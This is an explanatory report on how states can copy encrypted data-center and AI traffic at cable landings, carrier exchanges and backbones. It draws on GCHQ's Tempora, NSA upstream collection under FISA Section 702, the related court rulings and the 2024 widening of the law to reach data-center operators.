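# State interception of encrypted data-center traffic at cable landings and national carriers

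## How data-center traffic reaches the cable, and where it can be copied

Cable interception is the copying of telephone and internet traffic from the fiber-optic lines that carry it between cities and continents. A government is well placed to do this on its own territory because long-distance traffic there passes through a small number of buildings: the telecom carriers' exchanges and the landing stations where undersea cables join the land network. More than 400 undersea cables carry roughly 99 per cent of intercontinental internet traffic, according to *The new geopolitics of undersea data cables* (Specht, 2026).

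Data centers that train and serve AI models depend on the same lines. When a company builds one abroad, the government of that country (the host state) has authority over the carriers and landing stations that connect it to the rest of the world, even if the company owns every server inside. The traffic includes users' conversations with models, data for training runs and sometimes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. Operators encrypt much of this traffic, so copying the signal does not by itself reveal the content. The question here is what a state can learn if it controls the path but not the servers. A state can also seize the servers, or forge the routing announcements that steer internet traffic or the certificates that prove a server's identity, but those attacks have different defences and fall outside this question.

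### From the server to the sea

Suppose an engineer sends a one-gigabyte file from a data center in the host state to another continent. The file starts in readable form in the memory of a server that the company owns. The company controls access to the server if it also owns the building, but if it rents the space, the landlord can enter too. The sending program normally encrypts the file, often with TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. The server then splits the result into about 700,000 packets of up to about 1,500 bytes, each with a destination address at the front.

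Some operators do not encrypt all traffic inside their own premises. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* (2017) states that Google encrypts data that moves outside the physical boundaries it controls. Inside those boundaries, Dark Reading's *Google Sheds Light on Data Encryption Practices* reported, Google checked the origin and integrity of data but did not always encrypt it, so a cable between two racks could carry the file unencrypted. Which cables could carry unencrypted data depended on where Google drew the boundary.

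The packets leave through the border router, the machine that joins the data center's network to the lines outside. The operator usually owns it and keeps it in a locked room on site. A router forwards each packet by its destination address, so the address is readable here even when the file is not. The router can then add link encryption, which covers the traffic on one line until the device at the far end removes it.

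An optical transponder then turns the electrical signal into light of one exact wavelength. Other transponders use other wavelengths, and a multiplexer combines all the wavelengths on a single fiber. Some transponders can also encrypt the traffic. Depending on the lease, either the data-center operator or the carrier owns the transponder, and a carrier that owns one needs access to the room where it is installed.

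Outside the data center, traffic runs through metro fiber in ducts under the streets. A carrier or another local company usually owns the ducts. Most of the route has no locked rooms, only manholes and splice boxes that the owner's technicians can open. The only encryption on the traffic here is whatever the data-center operator applied on its own premises.

At the carrier exchange, where carriers hand traffic to one another, the carrier owns the racks and controls access to the building. Unless the operator has leased an unbroken fiber strand to the coast, the carrier's equipment separates the wavelengths here, converts them to electrical signals and reads the packet addresses again. Link encryption between the data center and the exchange ends at this point, but TLS encrypts the file end to end. Only the two servers have the key, so no device on the path between them can read the file.

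The exchange is a more convenient place for a tap than the shore. *Declaration of Dr. Brian Reid* (Reid, 2018), written for plaintiffs suing the US National Security Agency, explains that anyone tapping a multiplexed fiber must first separate its wavelengths and normally needs one monitoring device for each. Twelve wavelengths on a long strand were common in the early 2000s. At an exchange, the carrier has already separated the wavelengths. Parts of one message may also travel over different fibers, so a tap further inland, where the parts rejoin, has a better chance of catching them all. It also picks up far more domestic traffic, which an agency interested in foreigners then has to filter out.

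The cable's owner, or a local carrier acting as its landing partner, usually controls access to the landing station. Submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) converts between the light on the undersea fiber and the electrical signals of the land network. According to *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft order from the US Federal Communications Commission, SLTE can be in the landing station or further inland in a data center. If it is inland, only light passes through the station, and anyone tapping it there has to deal with all the multiplexed wavelengths. If it is in the station, the signal is briefly electrical there, before the SLTE applies any encryption of its own.

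The file then crosses the seabed. Undersea cables have few strands because their amplifiers draw power from the shore; Reid mentions a transpacific cable with six, against 768 in common land cables. Groups of carriers once built most of these systems, but Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft now finance a large and growing share of new capacity, as Specht notes. On the far shore, the file passes through the same kinds of equipment in reverse order, under a second government with the same opportunities to copy it.

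### Owned cable, dark fiber and leased capacity

How much of this chain a foreign operator controls depends on what it has bought. Dark fiber is a strand without equipment at its ends, so the customer supplies the equipment that sends light through it. A customer that buys leased, or "lit", capacity buys only the transport of its data. Spectrum sharing is between the two, with several customers each using a band of wavelengths on one strand. Undersea contracts run from one to five years for short leases and from 10 to 20 years for indefeasible rights of use.

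| Arrangement | What the customer runs | What stays in other hands |
|---|---|---|
| Owned cable or fiber pair | Terminal equipment, link encryption, monitoring of the light | Often the landing station and the land route beyond it |
| Leased dark fiber | Its own terminal equipment and network operations center | The glass, the ducts, the undersea amplifiers, repairs |
| Shared spectrum | Its own transponders within one band | All of the above, plus the equipment that combines the bands |
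| Leased capacity | The routers at either end | Everything between them, including the transponders |

A customer that leases capacity hands its packets to the carrier's transponder, so the carrier has them in electrical form. The carrier has only ciphertext if the customer encrypted the packets first, but if the carrier runs the encryption service, it also has the key, which the host state can demand. According to the FCC's draft, a company that leases its terminal equipment to someone else may still be able to access, monitor and control the traffic, and could view or stop it in an emergency.

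Owning the cable reduces this exposure but does not eliminate it. *GCHQ and UK Mass Surveillance* is the British campaign group Open Rights Group's digest of the documents Edward Snowden leaked. It describes access to undersea cables through companies that owned them, a company that only held capacity on one, and the landing partner for another owner's cable system. The leak also included evidence of Tempora, Britain's programme for storing cable traffic in bulk.

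Governments have begun to treat terminal equipment as sensitive in itself. On 25 June 2026 the FCC (2026) voted to require owners and operators of SLTE on cables that land in the United States to hold licences. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, called the equipment "probably the most vulnerable part of the cable system" in an FCC statement. Microsoft and several cable-industry groups had opposed licensing, while the Department of Homeland Security and the AI company Anthropic supported it. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026) reported an industry coalition's complaint to the commission that Anthropic's comments on cable security contained technical errors. In August the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, called for the licence conditions to also cover repair firms, network operations centers and firmware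 suppliers, since they too have access to the equipment.

The rules took effect only in part. The notice that the FCC (2026) published in July set 25 September as the general starting date but indefinitely postponed many sections, including the one that contained the licensing requirement in the June draft. The vote is evidence of how one government ranks the equipment, not that anyone has tapped it. The commission is worried about foreign adversaries with access to machines on American soil, but a foreign data-center operator can apply the same reasoning to its host state.

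### How a splitter copies light

The simplest passive tap, a device that copies the signal on a fiber without altering it, is an optical splitter. Inside it, two glass cores run so close together that part of the light crosses from one to the other. One fiber goes in and two come out, both carrying the same pattern of light. The model at the AT&T exchange in San Francisco that Reid examined on paper divided the light 50/50 and used no electricity. A splitter cannot select traffic, so it copies every packet on the strand, and computers further along the second fiber select what to keep. Reid says this arrangement is used because a router that had to inspect every message in line would lose most of its capacity.

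The sender may not notice the splitter because the original packets still arrive unchanged and with no meaningful delay. A 50/50 splitter removes half the light, a loss of 3 decibels. Ordinary fiber loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometer, so the splitter weakens the signal as much as 15 more kilometers of fiber would. Receivers can tolerate some loss, and an amplifier can make up the rest. Technicians have to cut the fiber to insert the splitter, which causes a short outage that looks like maintenance to a customer.

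A customer who runs the transponders on a dark fiber can log the received optical power and would see a lasting drop of 3 decibels, though the carrier could attribute the drop to a repair. A customer with leased capacity does not measure the optical power, so it would not see the drop.

A tapper can also take much less than half, for instance by bending the fiber until a little light leaks out. Adhikari and Nötzel (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Eavesdropper Detection in Optical Fiber via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering*, calculated how small a leak an operator could detect by sending test light through the fiber and measuring how it interacts with sound waves in the glass. If a tap removes a small fraction ρ of the light, and the operator sends k probes of energy E, the smallest detectable tap follows

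ρ_min ∝ 1 / √(kE).

The number of probes needed therefore grows as 1/ρ². A tap that takes 1 per cent of the light requires about a hundred times as many probes to detect as one that takes 10 per cent, so the tapper has about a hundred times as long before the alarm. Adhikari and Nötzel's upper bound on the stolen data grows at the same rate. The bound is generous, because the tapper would still have to recover a readable signal from very faint light.

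Better detectors help somewhat. *Quantum Information-Theoretic Analysis of Optical Fiber Sensing via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering* (2026) compares receivers for weak test light and finds that counting single photons comes close to the physical limit, while heterodyne detection, which mixes the light with a reference beam, does worse. Both papers offer calculations rather than trials on a working line, and the 2026 paper's numerical example covers only 100 half-meter segments. A more basic problem is that the carrier is best placed to run such a test on a leased line, and a carrier under orders from the host state already knows about the tap.

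A splitter only copies traffic. To alter it, an attacker needs a powered device in the line, or a machine elsewhere that sends forged packets into it. Open Rights Group describes cable-side equipment that can send such packets. Alteration also leaves evidence, because modern encryption attaches a check value to the data and the receiver rejects anything whose value does not match. These checks cannot detect passive copying, because the original arrives intact.

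### Envelope, letter and inference

Open Rights Group compares the two parts of a communication to an envelope and the letter inside. The letter is the content. The address, postmark and weight are metadata, which is data about a communication other than its content. A postal clerk who handles all of one household's mail but never opens it might see an envelope from a maternity clinic in March, then one every month, and in September a heavy parcel from a shop that sells prams, and conclude that the household expects a baby. Drawing inferences from the timing, size, direction and endpoints of messages without reading them is called traffic analysis. The inferences can be wrong, since the pram may be a present for a niece.

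TLS hides the contents of a one-gigabyte file, but someone tapping the line can still see two internet addresses, a starting time and a total size of slightly more than one gigabyte, because encryption adds little to the length of the data. Link encryption can also hide the internet addresses, at least between the two ends of the link.

### Agreeing a key on a watched line

Two machines that have never communicated before must agree on a secret key over a line that the host state is watching. The usual method descends from one that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. In an example with small numbers, both machines openly agree on 23 and 5. The first picks a secret, 7, computes 5⁷, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The second picks 3 and sends 10, calculated the same way. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder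 after dividing by 23. Both 10⁷ and 17³ leave 14, which becomes the key. The watcher has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10, but neither secret. Trying every possibility would reveal secrets this small in seconds, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find them in any useful time at the sizes used in practice. The server also signs its part of the exchange with a long-term key, so that nobody in the middle can pose as the server and agree on separate keys with each side.

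Forward secrecy comes from choosing new secrets for every session and erasing them afterwards. In older versions of TLS, a browser could instead encrypt the session key with the server's long-term key and send it to the server. An agency that had stored years of such traffic could decrypt all of it by stealing that one key or obtaining it with a court order. With forward secrecy, the long-term key is used only for signing, so stealing it does not decrypt earlier recordings. Anyone who later finds a way to compute the secrets from the exchanged numbers could still decrypt those recordings, and a large enough quantum computer could do this.

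## Tempora: Britain's taps at the cable landings

Tempora is one of the best-documented cases of a state copying traffic where undersea cables come ashore. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, built it to store internet traffic for a few days so that analysts could search it later. Britain's location helped because a quarter of internet traffic passed through the country, according to the Channel 4 News report quoted in Statewatch's *Spy cable revealed*. Open Rights Group dates the first trials to 2008 and the launch to 2011.

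Most public knowledge of Tempora comes from the documents that Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. Some newspapers' copies have since started to disappear from the web. *The Libroot collective launched a new archive containing all the Snowden files* (2026) reports that the collective put all 813 published documents into the archive on 19 November 2026. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights said that the British government neither confirmed nor denied that Tempora existed. But the government did describe its interception systems to Parliament and to judges, and much of what it said matches the leaked documents.

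### From the cable to the buffer

The fullest description of Tempora is GCHQ's *TEMPORA*, a page written for the agency's internal wiki in May 2012. Its account begins after cable companies had tapped the traffic by installing equipment that duplicated it. GCHQ then attached probes, which it called "processors", to individual channels within a strand. Each channel, which British officials call a bearer, carried 10 gigabits per second.

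Software next sorted the traffic by type. It kept web browsing, email, social media, chat, internet calls and virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt all traffic between two points. It blocked bulky traffic of little value, such as peer-to-peer downloads. The GCHQ page gives a figure of about 30 per cent of each link, but its wording is unclear about whether this is the share kept or discarded. Open Rights Group takes it as the share kept.

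The system had to reassemble the packets into whole emails, calls and browsing sessions. It then compared the results with selectors, which are identifiers such as known targets' phone numbers or email addresses. Matches went into long-term databases, according to Open Rights Group.

The rest stayed in the buffer. GCHQ kept full sessions for three working days and metadata for up to 30 days. Analysts searched both with XKEYSCORE, a system the NSA had created. An analyst who first heard of a suspect's address on Thursday could therefore look up what it had sent on Tuesday, before anyone had reason to watch it. In May 2012, more than 300 GCHQ analysts and about 250 from the NSA could run such searches.

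Because the data was stored close to the taps, the agency could send queries to the local stores and bring back only the results. The buffer was still large. The wiki page lists 46 links of 10 gigabits per second feeding it. If every link had run full and the software had kept 30 per cent, the buffer would have taken in about 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) a day, or about 4.5 petabytes over three days. If 30 per cent was instead the share discarded, the three-day total would have been a little over 10 petabytes. Few links run full all the time, so the real amounts were probably smaller.

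### How many cables, and how many links

In June 2013 the Guardian reported that GCHQ had tapped more than 200 fiber-optic cables, a figure that Human Rights Watch and Rappler repeated. The Hacker News (2013) instead described the 200 as internet links of 10 gigabits per second each. This description is more plausible, because the leaked documents on cable access cover only 63 cables or landing stations, and one cable can carry dozens of links.

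| Figure | What it counts | Document behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 63, with at least 114 access points | Undersea cables or landing stations that companies opened to GCHQ | Leaked cable-access documents, including a list from 2010, as digested by Open Rights Group |
| 592 | 10-gigabit links that GCHQ could access in 2010 | Leaked documents, as digested by Open Rights Group |
| More than 200 | Links that GCHQ had tapped by 2012 | Documents the Guardian saw, relayed by Rappler |
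| 46 | Links feeding the buffer in May 2012 | The internal GCHQ page |

GCHQ could send home only about a tenth of the capacity it had access to in 2010, so it had to choose. Its aim, according to the wiki page, was to put the best 7.5 per cent of its access into the buffer. These figures are reasonably consistent with the 46 links, which are just under 8 per cent of 592. The 2010 list includes cables as far away as Malta, Japan and the Caribbean, and seven of the 46 links fed a processing center that was apparently in Oman.

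The 592 bearers are 0.6 per cent of the worldwide total, which the European Court of Human Rights put at about 100,000. A parliamentary committee was therefore accurate when it reported in 2015 that GCHQ targeted a very small percentage of bearers. But according to documents that The Intercept (2014) described, the same system was monitoring some 46 billion "events" a day by 2012, after a 7,000-fold increase in the data collected over five years.

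### Access through companies

GCHQ gave its partner companies codenames. In August 2013 the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung identified seven of the companies, including BT ("Remedy"), Verizon Business ("Dacron") and the cable business that Vodafone had bought from Cable & Wireless ("Gerontic"). The leaked cable list records what right each partner held in each cable. GCHQ could reach TAT-14, a cable that carried traffic to Germany, through any of four companies that owned part of it. On a cable between Denmark and Poland, its partner was BT, which held capacity on the cable but owned no part of it.

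The likeliest explanation for why a lease was enough is that GCHQ collected channel by channel. A company that leases capacity receives its channels at the end of the cable and can copy them there without involving the cable's owner. It cannot copy wavelengths it doesn't receive, so a lease gives access to only part of a cable. This explanation is not documented, because the list gives the type of access but not the wiring.

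As a landing partner in Cornwall, Cable & Wireless brought ashore cables that belonged to the Indian company Reliance, and the documents suggest that it helped GCHQ collect from them at a point codenamed Nigella. Open Rights Group says GCHQ also hacked into the cable system. Nigella fed an operation that the NSA ranked as its fourth-largest of this kind, with about a tenth of the total collected. Reliance did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

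Accounts differ on how far the companies acted under compulsion. Vodafone said that warrants oblige it to provide some access, that it does no more than the law requires, and that the law forbids it to describe the process. But the documents show that Cable & Wireless told GCHQ about new opportunities to tap traffic. A GCHQ employee worked full time inside the company from February 2009, and the government paid it more than £5 million as part of an annual lease for access to the cables. Open Rights Group adds that the company appears to have helped shape the traffic to improve collection. A warrant may well have required the access, but the payments and joint planning look more like a business relationship, and the carrier's foreign customers would not have learned of either.

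### What the government disclosed

The March 2015 report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee described two GCHQ systems without using the leaked codenames. One compared traffic on selected bearers with a list of simple selectors and immediately discarded whatever did not match. The other, which ran on fewer bearers, filtered out the material least likely to be useful and then ran complex queries on the rest. Analysts could open only the items that these queries had put on an index.

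The government later told the European Court of Human Rights that it kept traffic for a few days to run complex queries, consistent with the three days on the leaked page. It kept metadata that had matched nothing for up to several months, longer than the 30 days on the leaked page.

In 2015, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the British intelligence services, found that GCHQ had intercepted messages of Amnesty International and the Legal Resources Centre. The tribunal held the interception itself lawful in both cases, but found that GCHQ had kept Amnesty's emails for longer than its own rules allowed and had selected the Centre's messages for examination without following its procedure.

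### The argument over bulk interception

The packets of one message can take different and unpredictable routes. The government therefore argued that GCHQ has to copy everything on a selection of bearers to obtain even a small proportion of a known target's messages abroad. Bulk copies also let analysts find threats they did not know about. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had access to secret material, considered targeted interception, human sources and commercial cyber-defence products as alternatives, and concluded that no combination of them could replace the bulk power.

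Rappler also relayed the Guardian's report that the collection had led to the jailing of a British terror cell and the arrest of three people in London who were planning attacks before the 2012 Olympics. These cases are evidence that the collection was useful, but they don't show whether narrower interception would have found the same people.

The campaign groups and journalists who brought the case argued that bulk interception was neither necessary nor proportionate. They said that if states were to have the power at all, independent judges should approve the warrants and selectors, a search for a named person should require reasonable suspicion, and states should notify the target afterwards where this would do no serious harm.

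The two sides also disagreed about when the intrusion begins. The government said that a message left unread for a few days in an "amorphous soup" of data hardly affected anyone's privacy. The applicants compared the stored data to a well-indexed library. The leaked wiki page supports the applicants here, because it describes how easily analysts can search and sort the buffer's contents. But the government was right that most of the content would disappear unread.

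### What the court accepted and rejected

On 25 May 2021, the court's Grand Chamber accepted that European states may intercept in bulk to protect national security, and called the power vitally important for identifying threats. It found that the British rules on how long to keep content and on sharing it with foreign agencies were broadly adequate, and that the tribunal offered a real remedy. But it divided interception into stages, from first copying to final use, and held that the intrusion grows at each stage. It therefore required states to have "end-to-end safeguards".

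Britain's safeguards fell short in three ways:

- A government minister approved the warrants, and no independent body did.
- Applications for warrants did not have to state the categories of selectors that GCHQ would use.
- Analysts could add selectors linked to an identifiable person without prior approval from anyone else in the agency.

The court also criticised the certificates that set out what analysts could examine, because they described it in very general terms, such as material on terrorism. It found a violation of the right to privacy and, as Voorhoof (2021) explains in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, of journalists' right to protect their sources.

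Big Brother Watch, the lead applicant, welcomed the ruling in *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe’s highest human rights court* (2021) as requiring independent or judicial authorisation in advance. The European Court of Human Rights required authorisation by a body independent of the executive, which did not have to be a judge. Some members of the court thought the majority too lenient, and a separate opinion attached to the judgment called for clearer minimum safeguards and a stricter assessment.

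### The law since 2016

The court examined the rules as they stood in November 2017, under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Parliament had replaced them by the time of the ruling. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, mostly in operation by the summer of 2018, kept bulk interception alongside bulk powers to acquire communications data, hack equipment and hold personal datasets. A minister still issues a bulk interception warrant, but a Judicial Commissioner, who holds or has held high judicial office, must also approve it. This addresses the lack of independent approval, although the court did not rule on the new Act.

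Parliament amended the Act in 2024, and the changes came into force that October. They concern rules related to bulk interception more than the interception itself. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the office that oversees these powers, describes new rules for bulk personal datasets and a requirement that telecom operators report personal data breaches connected with interception. The *Explanatory Notes to the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024) also list changes to the notices regime, under which ministers can require operators to retain data or maintain technical capabilities.

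One of the court's criticisms has a close parallel in the current system. Each bulk warrant must list the operational purposes for which analysts may examine material. According to IPCO, the intelligence agencies rely on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and no agency has ever applied to modify one. The lists therefore do little to narrow what analysts may look for. The commissioner was satisfied that the warrants met the legal test in 2024, but was investigating whether the purposes could be more specific and planned to finish in 2025.

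Journalists are better protected than they were, because the commissioner's office must now approve in advance any attempt to pick out confidential journalistic material or sources from bulk interception. A gap remains for intelligence that GCHQ receives from foreign partners, which can include legally privileged messages. The commissioner has asked the government to make GCHQ legally bound to refer such material to a Judicial Commissioner, which it now does voluntarily.

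The commissioner reported good compliance overall, but critics object to the rules themselves. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* argued that the draft codes under the 2024 Act left room for arbitrary use and risked continued breaches of privacy law. It dealt with datasets and notices, not the cable taps.

These safeguards do little to keep a foreign company's traffic confidential. They determine who approves the copying and which messages an analyst may open, but they do not exempt a data center's traffic from being copied or opened.

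### What the buffer holds when most traffic is ciphertext

In 2012 the taps could deliver readable emails and web pages. Where TLS protects the traffic, the same equipment would fill the buffer with ciphertext. If the engineer's one-gigabyte file crossed a tapped link in Britain, the software could not search it for keywords or email addresses, but it could match the internet addresses on the packets. The buffer would keep those addresses, with the times and sizes, for up to 30 days. If the file travelled through a VPN between two of the company's sites, the addresses would be those of the VPN's endpoints.

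The European Court of Human Rights refused to assume that collecting metadata is less intrusive than collecting content. It reasoned that encrypted content may reveal nothing, while the metadata can still reveal who the sender and recipient are, where they are and what equipment they use. The judges were thinking of people, but the same kind of record would show which data centers exchange traffic and at what hours.

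The ordinary filters that block bulky downloads might discard a very large transfer before it reached the buffer. But the GCHQ page lists VPN traffic among the types to keep and mentions rules based on IP subnets, which are blocks of neighbouring internet addresses. An agency interested in one data center could write a rule to keep all traffic to and from that center's addresses. The published documents, which predate today's large AI data centers, show only that the design allowed this, not that GCHQ did it to an AI company.

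Storage limits how much ciphertext an agency can keep. A single 10-gigabit link at full capacity carries about 108 terabytes a day, or 39 petabytes a year, so keeping everything from hundreds of links would be very expensive, while keeping one selected gigabyte costs almost nothing. The government told the court that it normally deleted selected communications within a few months, but that analysts could make a case for keeping them longer in exceptional circumstances. An agency could therefore keep an encrypted file and try to decrypt it later.

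## Upstream collection: the American taps on carrier backbones

Tempora stored traffic and let analysts search it later. In the best-known American programme on carriers' backbones, the high-capacity lines between cities and cable landings, equipment instead compares traffic with a list of selectors as it passes, and the NSA keeps only the matches. American officials call this upstream collection. Its legal basis is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress added the section in 2008 so that agencies could collect foreigners' communications from companies in the United States without a separate court order for each target.

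The most detailed official account of upstream collection is a 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. The NSA has since stopped one of the practices the report describes.

### From the court to the carrier

Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court certifications that name the kinds of intelligence the agencies may collect, along with procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the results. The court checks whether the certifications and procedures comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but it does not approve individual targets.

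According to the annual report of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), the court has approved four topics: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, illegal drugs. The court rejected the first version of the drugs certification in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans' information strictly enough, and the government had to amend those rules.

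The NSA chooses the individual targets. To target someone, an analyst needs a selector that the person uses, which cannot be a keyword or a personal name. The analyst must check several sources and conclude that the person is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have or receive intelligence on an approved topic. This standard is lower than probable cause, which the government must normally show for FISA surveillance of people inside the country. Two senior analysts review each request before the NSA sends the selector to a company.

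The company receives a written directive from the Attorney General and the director. It can challenge the directive before the surveillance court but cannot ignore it. For upstream collection, the directives go to the carriers that run the backbone. PCLOB explains that a target may use a foreign phone or internet company that the American government cannot compel, but whose traffic may still cross American lines.

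### Two screens on the backbone

Internet traffic on a monitored circuit has to pass two screens before it enters a government database. The first is meant to remove domestic traffic, mainly by checking whether the internet addresses at both ends appear to be in the United States. The second searches what remains for a selector. The NSA designed the collection devices, according to PCLOB, and the carrier must help the agency acquire traffic from its circuits.

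The first screen sometimes mistakes domestic messages for foreign ones, because an email from Chicago to Miami may travel through a server abroad. The surveillance court estimated that up to 0.197 per cent of what the NSA acquired could be wholly domestic. The NSA acquired 13.25 million internet transactions upstream between January and June 2011, according to a court opinion cited by the digital-rights group EFF (2014). At twice that number for a full year, or 26.5 million, the court's upper estimate would come to about 52,000 domestic communications.

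ODNI states that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, since someone has to justify every selector. The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the programme, says the government scans nearly all the backbone traffic that enters or leaves the country. The two statements are compatible, because ODNI is describing what the agencies keep and the Brennan Center is describing what the equipment examines. The government has not disclosed how many circuits it scans, so the Brennan Center's "nearly all" is hard to check. But a scan has to read other people's traffic to find the targets' traffic.

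### Bundled messages and the end of "about" collection

The devices collect transactions, which are sets of data that travel together. A transaction may be a single email or a webmail inbox that loads with dozens of messages at once. If one message matched a selector, the NSA took the whole transaction because it could not build a filter to separate the messages. Internet services changed their formats too often for such a filter to keep working.

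About a tenth of the transactions the NSA collected in 2011 were bundles of several messages. The court estimated that the user whose messages were bundled was the target in 300,000 to 400,000 of them a year. In at least 1.3 million, the user was someone else outside the United States, and the NSA also collected that person's other messages in the bundle.

The court had approved the programme for more than two years without understanding this. The government explained it in May 2011, and in October Judge John Bates held that the NSA's rules for handling the data it collected violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The agency tightened the rules and eventually deleted all the upstream internet data it had collected before the change.

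A second dispute was over the NSA's collection of messages that were neither to nor from a target but "about" one, such as an email between two other people that mentioned the target's email address in its text. The surveillance court accepted this in 2008. In April 2017 the NSA stopped the practice, after telling the court that analysts had broken the rules on searching upstream data for information about Americans. In 2024 Congress removed the option to resume it.

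The change reduced what the NSA keeps, but it probably did less to limit what the equipment reads. The internet address at the front of a packet does not include an email address, so to identify an email's sender, the equipment has to scan inside the packet, where the message is.

### Collection from providers, and collection abroad

Most Section 702 collection takes place away from the backbone. Under the programme's PRISM component, the FBI sends selectors on the NSA's behalf to companies that run email and other internet services, and the companies hand over messages sent to or from those selectors. PRISM supplied 91 per cent of the internet communications the NSA acquired under Section 702 in mid-2011. If upstream transactions made up the other 9 per cent, the total was about 290 million a year. The Brennan Center's claim that the government acquires "hundreds of millions" of communications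 a year therefore fits Section 702 as a whole, but not the backbone taps alone.

The programme has grown since then. PCLOB reports 89,138 targets for 2013, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports ODNI's estimate of 349,823 for 2025. Both figures cover PRISM and upstream collection together, and neither measures how much traffic the carriers scan.

Outside the United States, the NSA works mainly under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. The agency needs no court approval to collect from foreigners abroad under the order, but the order does not let it compel companies to help, so it has to rely on its own taps, foreign partners or willing companies.

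| | Where the NSA collects | Company's part | Court's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Backbone circuits in the United States | Carrier must help | Approves topics and procedures each year |
| PRISM | Service providers in the United States | Provider must hand over messages | The same |
| Executive Order 12333 | Mainly abroad | Order does not compel help | None |

In its second report on Section 702, from 2023, PCLOB warned that the government could sometimes use the executive order to obtain similar information. The board added, in a passage quoted by the Brennan Center, that Section 702 had stronger privacy safeguards. Another order, which President Biden signed in October 2022, extends some privacy protections to people of all nationalities and lets individuals from qualifying countries ask for a review of their complaints. Even so, no court has to approve a tap on a foreign data-center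 company's cables outside the United States.

### The room in San Francisco

The public learned of taps on American backbones before Section 702 existed. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, disclosed that the company's exchange on Folsom Street in San Francisco had a secure room, 641A, staffed by people the NSA had cleared. Splitters copied the light from AT&T's links with other carriers and sent the copies to this room. Klein's documents, on which Brian Reid based his declaration, also list equipment that could sort and analyse traffic.

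AT&T customers sued the company that year. In 2008 the act that created Section 702 also gave legal immunity to companies that had helped with earlier surveillance, and the courts dismissed the case. A second group of customers sued the NSA in *Jewel v. NSA*. They had to show that the agency had copied their own messages, but Klein did not know what happened to the data inside the room, and the government said a fuller answer would reveal state secrets. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that the customers had not proved they had standing, the right to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2022.

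The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued instead that it exchanges so much traffic with so many countries that some of it must cross any international link the NSA monitors. The operator of a large data center could make the same argument. In 2021 another appeals court agreed that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to go to trial, but ended the case because the government could not defend itself without disclosing secrets.

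The customers and Wikimedia lost their lawsuits without a ruling on whether the backbone taps were lawful. By then, PCLOB's 2014 report had confirmed that carriers, which it did not name, help the NSA collect communications from their backbones.

### Data centers and landlords since 2024

Section 702 directives could originally go only to "electronic communication service providers", such as carriers, email companies and cloud services. One company refused to comply, arguing that it was not such a provider. The surveillance court agreed in 2022, and its appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. The published opinions hide the company's name and business, but EFF cites a New York Times report that the company was a data center.

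Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that is used, or may be used, to carry or store communications. Hotels and other public accommodations, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt.

The definition therefore covers data-center operators and many commercial landlords. *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen written just before the amendment passed, concluded that the amendment could also reach cleaners, delivery staff and utility companies with access to the equipment. Supporters said the law had to catch up with changes in technology since 2008. The Brennan Center replied that the wording went far beyond the one type of provider at issue, a data center for cloud computing. More than 20 civil-society groups wrote to ask the government to declassify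 the fact that the provision was meant for data centers, according to the privacy group EPIC's note on the letter, *Wired* (2024).

Mark Warner, then the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the ECSP provision of FISA Section 702. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed But Remains Classified* reproduces a Senate proposal that would have limited the new directives to the type of service in the two court opinions. Because the opinions conceal that type, the public would still not have known who was covered. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defense bill, and the text ODNI printed in 2026 has no such limit.

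The wider definition matters to a foreign company that rents data-center space because its landlord, unlike a carrier, could reach the cables between its racks, where data may still be unencrypted. A directive could require the landlord to let the NSA use that access. The NSA would still be allowed to keep only the communications of its foreign targets, but the Brennan Center objects that a business that gives the agency access to its equipment has to trust it to take nothing else.

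### The lapse of June 2026

The House of Representatives voted down an extension of Section 702 on 11 June 2026, and the section expired at the end of the next day. Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain in effect until they expire, as do the legal protections for companies that obey them. The Brennan Center calculates that the government can keep collecting until 17 March 2027.

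Before the vote, Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, warned that this was "not a certainty". He predicted litigation and saw a real possibility that some collection would stop, News From The States reported. A precedent supports the government, however. When an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the court relied on wording similar to the present clause to rule that it could still enforce directives issued under that law.

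If Congress does nothing before the certification expires, the government will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each of the hundreds of thousands of targets it now follows under Section 702, which would be slow. Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton have also asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

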